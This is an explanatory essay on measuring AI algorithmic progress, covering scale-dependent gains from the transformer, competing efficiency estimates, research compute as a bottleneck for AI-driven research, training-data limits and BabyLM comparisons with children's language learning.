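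The exponents matter most. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the inventions that separate them help about equally at every scale. The LSTM has a smaller exponent, so its loss falls more slowly as compute increases, and it drops further behind. For an LSTM to match a retro transformer, its compute must grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.089/0.067, or about 1.33. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore roughly doubles its advantage. The next table shows the results, calculated from the rounded constants.

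| Compute used by the retro transformer | Times as much compute an LSTM needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 14 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 62 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 280 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1,300 |

Only the first row is close to the range of the experiments. The second row is roughly at the scale of 2017, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate the advantage at 77. Their figure is not far from earlier estimates, including one of 20 to 50 at 10^19 FLOP.

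The benefit of switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Chinchilla's also depends on scale, growing as budgets rise above those Kaplan's team tested.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the researchers used logarithms to calculate each gain's share.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithm |
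|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The changes in the first two rows multiply to a gain of about 1,300-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 88% of the explained gain of 3,360-fold. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, better tokenisation or untested inventions.

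The 3.7 is less certain than it looks, because it relies on the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants give about 2.4. Using them would change how the gain is divided between the first two rows but not the product of the two, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer under good scaling and then divided out the benefit of the newer rule.

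If these results hold, most of the gain from better methods came from very few ideas, which became valuable because developers kept buying more compute. That fits Sutton's account well, but it also gives design a larger role than his essay suggests, because a developer who had kept scaling up LSTMs would have needed over a thousand times as much compute to get the same result in 2023.

### One history and two baselines

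When an improvement helps more at larger scales, the measured rate of progress depends on which older design researchers use for comparison. For example, a company could train the same design, a transformer with mixture of experts, four years in a row, using 4.1 times as much compute each year (the average growth for notable models) and inventing nothing after the first year. The table uses the LSTM and retro-transformer curves above and a constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts.

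| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain measured against an LSTM | Gain measured against an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 570 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.1 × 10^20 | 900 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 1,430 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 2,270 | 2 |

The company's methods improve by 59% a year when measured against an LSTM (63% in Gundlach and colleagues' more detailed model), but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, but using the LSTM figure to forecast how fast the company will invent better designs would give a badly wrong answer.

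Shares of the credit are unstable for the same reason. Suppose progress consisted of moving from an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP to a retro transformer trained with 10^22. Compute grew by a factor of 10,000. The new design was worth a 62-fold increase in compute at the old scale and about a 1,300-fold increase at the new one. In logarithms, design's share of the total is 31% using the old scale and 44% using the new one. If we divide up the fall in loss instead, design gets 36% of the credit when it changes first and 31% when compute changes first. The Shapley value is the average, 34%. So a split such as "a third design, two-thirds compute" is incomplete unless it specifies the scale, the baseline and the unit.

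*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how an observer could mistake the effect of more compute for better methods. Economists usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute, and they estimate A by dividing capability by T. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10, or 100. Making the methods ten times better changes nothing, but doubling the compute raises capability to 20 × 20, or 400. Capability divided by compute rises from 10 to 20, so the observer concludes that the methods have become twice as good, although they haven't changed.

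Real systems don't follow that formula, since even small transformers beat small LSTMs. But it shows why rapid past progress in methods is weak evidence that progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Some of the gains that researchers attributed to better methods may have also depended on larger computers.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were too small to "show conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says they do. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as Gopher, and their largest LSTM had about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Applying the results at the scale of 2023 requires extrapolating the curves across about five orders of magnitude.

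Small errors in an exponent become very large over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by making the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller while holding the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had data. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay about this research, gives a gain of more than 20,000 for the same work, at 10^23 FLOP. The larger scale would only about double the 3,360 figure, so most of the difference must come from changes in the analysis. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes make up most of the total is much more robust, and held in all of these checks.

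The LSTM is the weakest part of the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues used only a basic one-layer version, because a two-layer version did worse at every size they tried. But researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, and then much of the 352 would disappear. The comparison could also err in the other direction, because the tests used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably have a bigger advantage on long texts.

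Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also supports the basic finding that scale matters. It separates inventions that need large amounts of compute from those that don't, and puts the transformer's gain at a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. The exact exponent is still uncertain, but training a few well-tuned LSTMs with a thousand times as much compute could provide a much better measurement.

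### Was the 2024 estimate biased?

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), the economist Parker Whitfill identifies a different problem with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Their formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year, which is plainly false. Whitfill points out that this would do little harm if good and bad methods were spread evenly among large and small projects, but laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

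The bias could go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, some of the improvement from methods is attributed to data, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If a laboratory with excellent methods uses only a modest amount of data because that is enough to outperform its competitors, the estimate is too high. In a simulation with a true rate of 45% a year, Whitfill got an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between data and unobserved quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

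To judge which is more likely, he compared the exponent for data in experiments that hold the methods fixed, about 0.37, with the one in Ho and colleagues' fit, about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing the yearly improvement by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large.

The correction would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold, because dividing the rate of growth by nine means taking the ninth root of the total gain. Nine years of better methods would then have cut the compute needed only to about a third. This is hard to believe, since the controlled comparison between LSTMs and transformers alone shows a larger gain on tiny networks.

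Whitfill calls the factor of nine very much a first pass, and at least part of it has a more innocent explanation. Leaving the unavoidable loss, the part that can never shrink, out of a formula makes every exponent look smaller. But it also makes the yearly improvement look smaller in the same proportion, so dividing one by the other cancels the error. Ho and colleagues found that putting the unavoidable loss back hardly changed their halving time. Whitfill's general objection still stands, and it applies to almost every estimate that relies on published models instead of controlled experiments.

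### From 1.6 to 60 times a year

Newer estimates use different data and mostly find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each built with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability increases with compute when methods stay the same. They attributed any improvement that compute could not explain to better methods. Their central result is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

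That number depends heavily on the choice of model family. It is 4 with LLaMA 2 and 20 with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute required falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

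The lowest estimate comes from a controlled experiment. Patel and Han (2026), in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained many combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Using the 2025 design and text together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year.

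| Estimate | Models | How it measures progress | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025, small | Controlled training runs, scored on tests | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Small experiments, extended to large scale | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Published models, scored on loss | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | Published models, scored on many tests | 6-fold |
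| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Most efficient published models at each capability | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The three lowest cover only the initial training on text. Test scores also reflect later refinement, including the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. A reasoning model may need less training compute to reach a given score but more compute each time someone uses it, and these estimates don't subtract that extra compute.

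MIRI also measured catch-up progress, meaning how little compute developers need to reach a capability that someone else has already reached. This is easier than reaching it first. One shortcut is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the small model, but someone has to train the large one first.

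Trend lines drawn through record-setting models can also give implausible rates of progress. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million. The estimated rate also depends on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months. Few models reach the hardest targets, and those that do appeared close together, so a short burst of progress looks like a permanent trend.

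Epoch AI itself guesses that the gain, including refinement, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. A figure in the middle of the table seems more plausible than either end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does far better on the MMLU test than GPT-3 did in 2020, with about the same training compute. Epoch AI calculates from GPT models without reasoning training that this sort of improvement amounts to a twofold to fivefold gain each year. So not all of the measured progress depends on larger compute budgets.

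Little of that improvement may be due to *design*, however. "Algorithmic progress" in these studies usually means everything that the growth of compute fails to explain, and Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that the name is misleading because most of it is better data. Patel and Han's experiment supports him, at least for small models. Over the six years, better text was worth a factor of 12.0 and better model designs a factor of 3.7. (Multiplying these gives 44, while the two together produced only about 15, so here too the separate gains overstate the combined one.)

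Patel and Han think the main benefit of the work on designs was to let developers use much more compute without training becoming unstable or impossibly slow, and a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that. A design that saves little compute in a small network may be necessary to train a large one, and in that case much of the progress that researchers attribute to compute depended on the design.

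## Can better designs be found without more computation?

If computing power stopped growing, researchers could still run experiments on the chips they already have. Progress would then depend on how much computation it takes to find a good idea and confirm that it works, and on whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of experiments.

### Most research compute goes into experiments

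Published training figures, such as the 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a company tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their spending on computing for research and development (R&D).

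| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending. Spending on experiments can also rise while final runs shrink. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its R&D computing budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

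A freeze on computing power would directly limit research, and companies could do little to prevent that. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024 and given the money to its researchers, they could have bought only about a tenth more computing for everything else. This spending suggests that companies find it hard to replace experiments with thought, although it doesn't prove that they need every experiment.

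### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the ideas behind two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations that the developers used in the initial training of these models and their direct predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including the models in ablation experiments.

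He recorded the combined speed of the chips separately, because some ideas need many machines for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among many chips, took hardly any computation to test, but its inventors used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP used in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 |
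| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

The transformer was remarkably cheap. A single H100 at its theoretical peak could do all the arithmetic in that paper in about eleven hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so can be checked without a full training run. Among the others, the required FLOP grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4) and the required chip speed grew 2.1-fold. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase.

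Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half used no more FLOP than training GPT-2 did in 2019, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The half that stayed within the GPT-2 limit, however, consists mostly of older innovations. All eight from 2024 on Barnett's list exceeded it, using at least 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP each. This may partly reflect habit, since researchers with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, and Barnett expects that they would use less computation if they had to. But his totals also leave out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and everything that closed laboratories keep secret. He counts the transformer and a minor adjustment as one innovation each, so half the innovations could represent much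 more or much less than half the progress.

### What a small experiment can miss

An experiment that uses little computation is useful only if its result also holds for large models. In an essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson describes tests that he and his colleagues at the University of Chicago ran on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at any size (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and a faster way of calculating attention) together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs, gave no gain in training.

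The 2019 paper "Fast Transformer Decoding" introduced multi-query attention and tested it mainly on models small enough that memory was not a problem. Its value became clear only as models grew, so a laboratory restricted to small models could easily have dropped it.

Josephson concludes that the largest advances have needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But in Barnett's list the transformer took little compute to develop, which counts against the part of that claim about development. Researchers can find an idea on small computers even if it is only valuable on large ones. They can also test a design at several small sizes and extrapolate, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer and the LSTM. However, the uncertainty grows quickly the further they extrapolate, and small runs can't reveal a fault that appears only at large scale.

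Small experiments can produce a shortlist of ideas, but finding out which ones work still takes more computation. Josephson adds that a leading company's "small experiment" may now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can use.

### DeepSeek's elevenfold saving

DeepSeek-V3 looks like a case of better design reducing the need for chips. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million, about eleven times as many. Josephson credits three design features: a mixture of experts, a form of attention that needs less memory, and the use of less precise numbers for some of the arithmetic.

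Meta used H100 chips, while DeepSeek, limited by American export controls, used H800s. Denain and Wu note that an H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. An H800 therefore does somewhat less work in an hour, so if anything the comparison understates DeepSeek's saving.

But both totals leave out the experiments. Barnett's list includes five innovations that DeepSeek developed or validated itself, and the published experiments behind them used a total of 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is almost as much as DeepMind used to train Gopher, and it excludes everything that DeepSeek tried and abandoned. DeepSeek also used a dozen innovations from other organisations, which had run their own experiments to develop them. DeepSeek's model is good evidence that a better design can greatly reduce *training* compute, but much weaker evidence that anyone can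 find such a design without using a lot of compute on experiments.

### How well can thought replace experiments?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per employee. When σ is near zero, adding more of one input is almost useless without more of the other.

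The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input a company uses, and so has the name "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

F = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of thinking that people or AI systems put into it, and F is the effective research effort that results. All three start at 1. Suppose that K stays at 1 and L rises to 10. If σ is 2, then p is ½ and F = (½ + ½√10)^2, or about 4.3. If σ is 0.5, then p is −1 and F = 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8. Raising both K and L to 10 would raise F to 10 at any σ.

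| Elasticity (σ) | Effort if thinking rises 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |

When the elasticity is below 1, effort has a ceiling that no number of researchers, however brilliant, could exceed without more compute. The table's equal weights are only for illustration. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, ten times the thinking would raise effort only 2.2-fold, instead of the 3.2-fold in the table.

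One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity between workers and machinery at 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 5. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that figures like this are a poor guide to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of workers to machinery changes about twofold, while the question here involves changes of many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might also be cleverer or faster. Factories have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment or stopping one early because the result is clear.

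Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The table shows why these two values would be hard to tell apart in advance. They give almost the same result with a tenfold increase in thinking, and differ clearly only with much larger increases.

### The same companies, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how far each company's ratio of research compute to staff rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

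Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. For the second, they replaced the amount of research compute with the number of experiments it could support at nearly the size of the company's largest models. This estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more of these large experiments.

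The same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose a company's wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the company's largest training run becomes 100 times bigger. The company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee.

| | Counting compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price compared with wages | Falls 10-fold | Rises 10-fold |
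| Amount per employee | Rises 100-fold | Doesn't change |
| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0 |

In the first column, the company buys far more of an input that has become cheap, so the inputs look like substitutes. In the second, it keeps buying the same number of experiments per employee even though each one costs ten times as much, so it seems unable to do without them. The real companies behaved similarly, because their largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper.

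The data can't show which column is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D computing as on final runs that year, though the press report may define research and training differently. A wrong ratio could distort both estimates, but only if the true ratio changed over time.

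The first estimate isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above 1 to below 1.

That side matters a great deal for whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate

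θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of today's algorithms, F is the research effort from the earlier formula and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so A raises F. If σ is above 1, that feedback makes progress run away whenever φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and progress runs away only if φ alone is greater than 1. But then a fixed team of human researchers could have caused the same explosion without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

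Forethought gives a reason to doubt that the elasticity is near zero. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If algorithmic progress required these experiments, it should have slowed, but there is no sign that it did. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't show that the elasticity is above 1.

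Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would be expensive, but the answer would no longer have to be inferred from the purchases of a few fast-growing companies. For now, the answer is still unknown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a new economic model of AI-run research, acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out.

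### Can AI systems supply the ideas?

AI systems already do some of the thinking in AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is enough to accelerate progress without more human staff or computing power. Their starting point is that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the researchers and experimental compute behind it. If those inputs stopped growing, better AI would have to triple research productivity each year just to maintain that pace.

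Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. Each point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive, compounded continuously, which amounts to a tripling over seven points.

They roughly estimate that the actual effect is 9% a point. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, the company's engineers said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. At that rate, seven points would make research about 1.9 times as productive, so progress would slow if other inputs stopped growing.

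Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest improvements may be worth more than the early ones. The calculation also leaves out evidence that some gains grow with scale. If they do, freezing training compute would weaken the feedback further.

Other company figures point to growing use. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions in AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. All these figures come from companies that sell the systems. The code and compute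 figures don't measure how many useful ideas resulted. Choosing well between research options is closer to having insight, but it doesn't include thinking of the options.

Outside evidence is more mixed. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive in early 2025. In a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with those of human experts, though a good rating doesn't show that an idea works. In 2026, Trehan and Chopra had AI systems attempt four research projects on their own and found weaknesses both in judging what was worth doing and in carrying it out.

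Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes little compute, such as making existing software run faster, and least with new architectures, where each test requires training a model. If they are right, gains from the easier work will run out. Suppose AI can reduce only half of the compute used in training. Even if it eliminated that half, training would be only twice as efficient. Further progress would have to come from the other half, where testing an idea still takes a lot of compute.

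## Is the limit data, or how well systems learn from it?

Besides chips and good designs, a company needs data to train its models. Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply of text grows far more slowly than the supply of compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text and fourfold growth a year for the compute that developers spend on initial training. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for about twice as much text, so demand for text about doubles every year.

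### How much text is there?

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI first tried to count the text available for training in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They found about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Their 2024 revision, which Epoch AI summarises under the same title, seems to be the newest estimate. It puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Developers will probably train on all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval).

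Very little of that thirtyfold increase came from new writing. Researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They had also learned that a model can go through the same text several times without much harm, which raised it another two to five times. So the amount of usable data partly depends on what people know about training. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a figure of about 10 trillion tokens for high-quality text, although Meta's Llama 3 had already used more than that in 2024.)

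The revised paper estimates that demand for training text will match the supply at about 400 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on that much text would have 20 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × (2 × 10^13) × (4 × 10^14), or about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 100 times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, developers will reach that level and run out of text in late 2028, a little over three years after Grok 4. Those who train smaller models on more text will run out sooner. Epoch AI calculated that using five times as much text per parameter would bring the date forward to 2027.

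Progress would not stop on that date. Developers could keep enlarging their models while using the same text, which Epoch AI thinks could help as much as an increase of up to a hundredfold in ordinary training compute before the benefit levels off. The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that running out of text would matter even less. With 300 trillion tokens, finite data would add about 0.011 to the loss, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla, so more text could reduce the loss only slightly. But this estimate extends the formula to 200 times as much text as Chinchilla used, and nobody knows what a model gains when its loss falls by the last hundredth of a point.

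### A child's hundred million words

People learn to talk from far less data than large language models are trained on. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 100 million words for one version of the contest and 10 million for another. The larger figure is round but plausible. Over twelve years, it comes to about 23,000 words a day, or about two and a half hours of speech.

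Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how much text they train on. Epoch AI reports that Llama 3 70B, an open model, was trained on 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla ratio. For 70 billion parameters, that is 14 trillion tokens. The table converts tokens to words at Epoch AI's rate of 0.8 words per token.

| | Words | Multiple of a child's 100 million |
|---|---|---|
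| Gopher (2021) | 240 billion | 2,400 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.1 trillion | 11,000 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 11 trillion | 110,000 |
| All usable public text | 240 trillion | 2.4 million |

The ratio is a little unfair to the models, because Llama 3 also learned organic chemistry, tax law and several programming languages, which no child does. The ratio therefore reflects both how much a system learned and how efficiently it learned. BabyLM's entrants avoid this problem by training a model on 100 million words and comparing it with a child. Two other replies would explain the gap without assuming that children have a better way of learning.

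### Does seeing make up the difference?

Children also see, hear and touch things. In 2024 Yann LeCun published an estimate of how much data sight alone adds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and he assumed each carries 10 bytes a second, or 20 megabytes a second in total. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and so has received roughly 10^15 bytes through the eyes. A language model trained on 10^13 tokens of two bytes each receives 2 × 10^13 bytes, about a fiftieth as much. Even the full 300 trillion tokens would come to only 6 × 10^14 bytes.

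Counting the data in tokens reverses the result. Epoch AI roughly equates one second of video with 30 tokens of text, which makes the child's 58 million seconds worth about 1.7 billion tokens, or about an eight-thousandth of what Llama 3 used. The childhood contains 50 times as much data as a language model's training set if we count what the nerve carries, but thousands of times less if we guess at what a learner could get from it. Most of what the nerve carries is repetition, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next.

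Children born blind learn to speak and reason without any of those 10^15 bytes. Their other senses bring in much less, so a large volume of sensory data can't be essential. How a child uses the data may matter more. A child can drop a cup to see what happens, but a language model in its initial training can't choose what to read next.

Machines with sensors don't necessarily learn quickly either. Transformer contrasts the 50 supervised hours that a teenager in Florida needs for a driving licence with the 200 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars have travelled. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven about 130,000 times as far. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move, and Waymo may not have needed every mile.

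### Could the genome hold the head start?

The other reply is that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already done much of the learning. Newborns minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. But evolution had to pass on what it learned mainly through the genome. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

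Evolution can't have handed down anything like a trained network, because the genome is too small to hold one. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 190 times the genome's capacity. Moravec pointed out that the genome can't hold a brain's wiring either, and that shortfall is much larger. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each of 10^14 synapses leads would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

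The human genome could easily carry a design for a learning system. Karpathy's miniature language model needs only 200 lines of code, and the genome's 750 megabytes leave room for a much more elaborate design, along with some built-in preferences and the instructions for the rest of the body. If inheritance explains why children need so few words to learn language, then machines mostly lack a better architecture or learning rule, which is a gap in architectural understanding.

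*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), an entry to that year's BabyLM contest, tests whether a small piece of built-in structure helps a network learn from limited data. Seven-month-old babies who hear syllables in an ABA pattern can recognise the pattern in new syllables, which suggests that they store the relation between syllables separately from the sounds. A standard transformer mixes the two, because its attention mechanism picks out an earlier word and passes on that word's content. The paper adds components that pass on how two words are related, together with an abstract label for the earlier word. After training on the same 10 million words, networks with these components did better on a grammar test than matching standard transformers, but giving more of the network to relations brought no further gain. The best model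 for the 100-million-word contest ranked sixth of 55 when the paper was written, which is a respectable result but doesn't show that the model learns as a child does.

### What BabyLM has found

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' latest full results, from the 2025 contest. It compares 32 models with GPT-BERT, the design that won in 2024, and with the older GPT-2 design. GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. The table shows average scores on the language tasks, using the best version of GPT-BERT at each size.

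| Design | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry of 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

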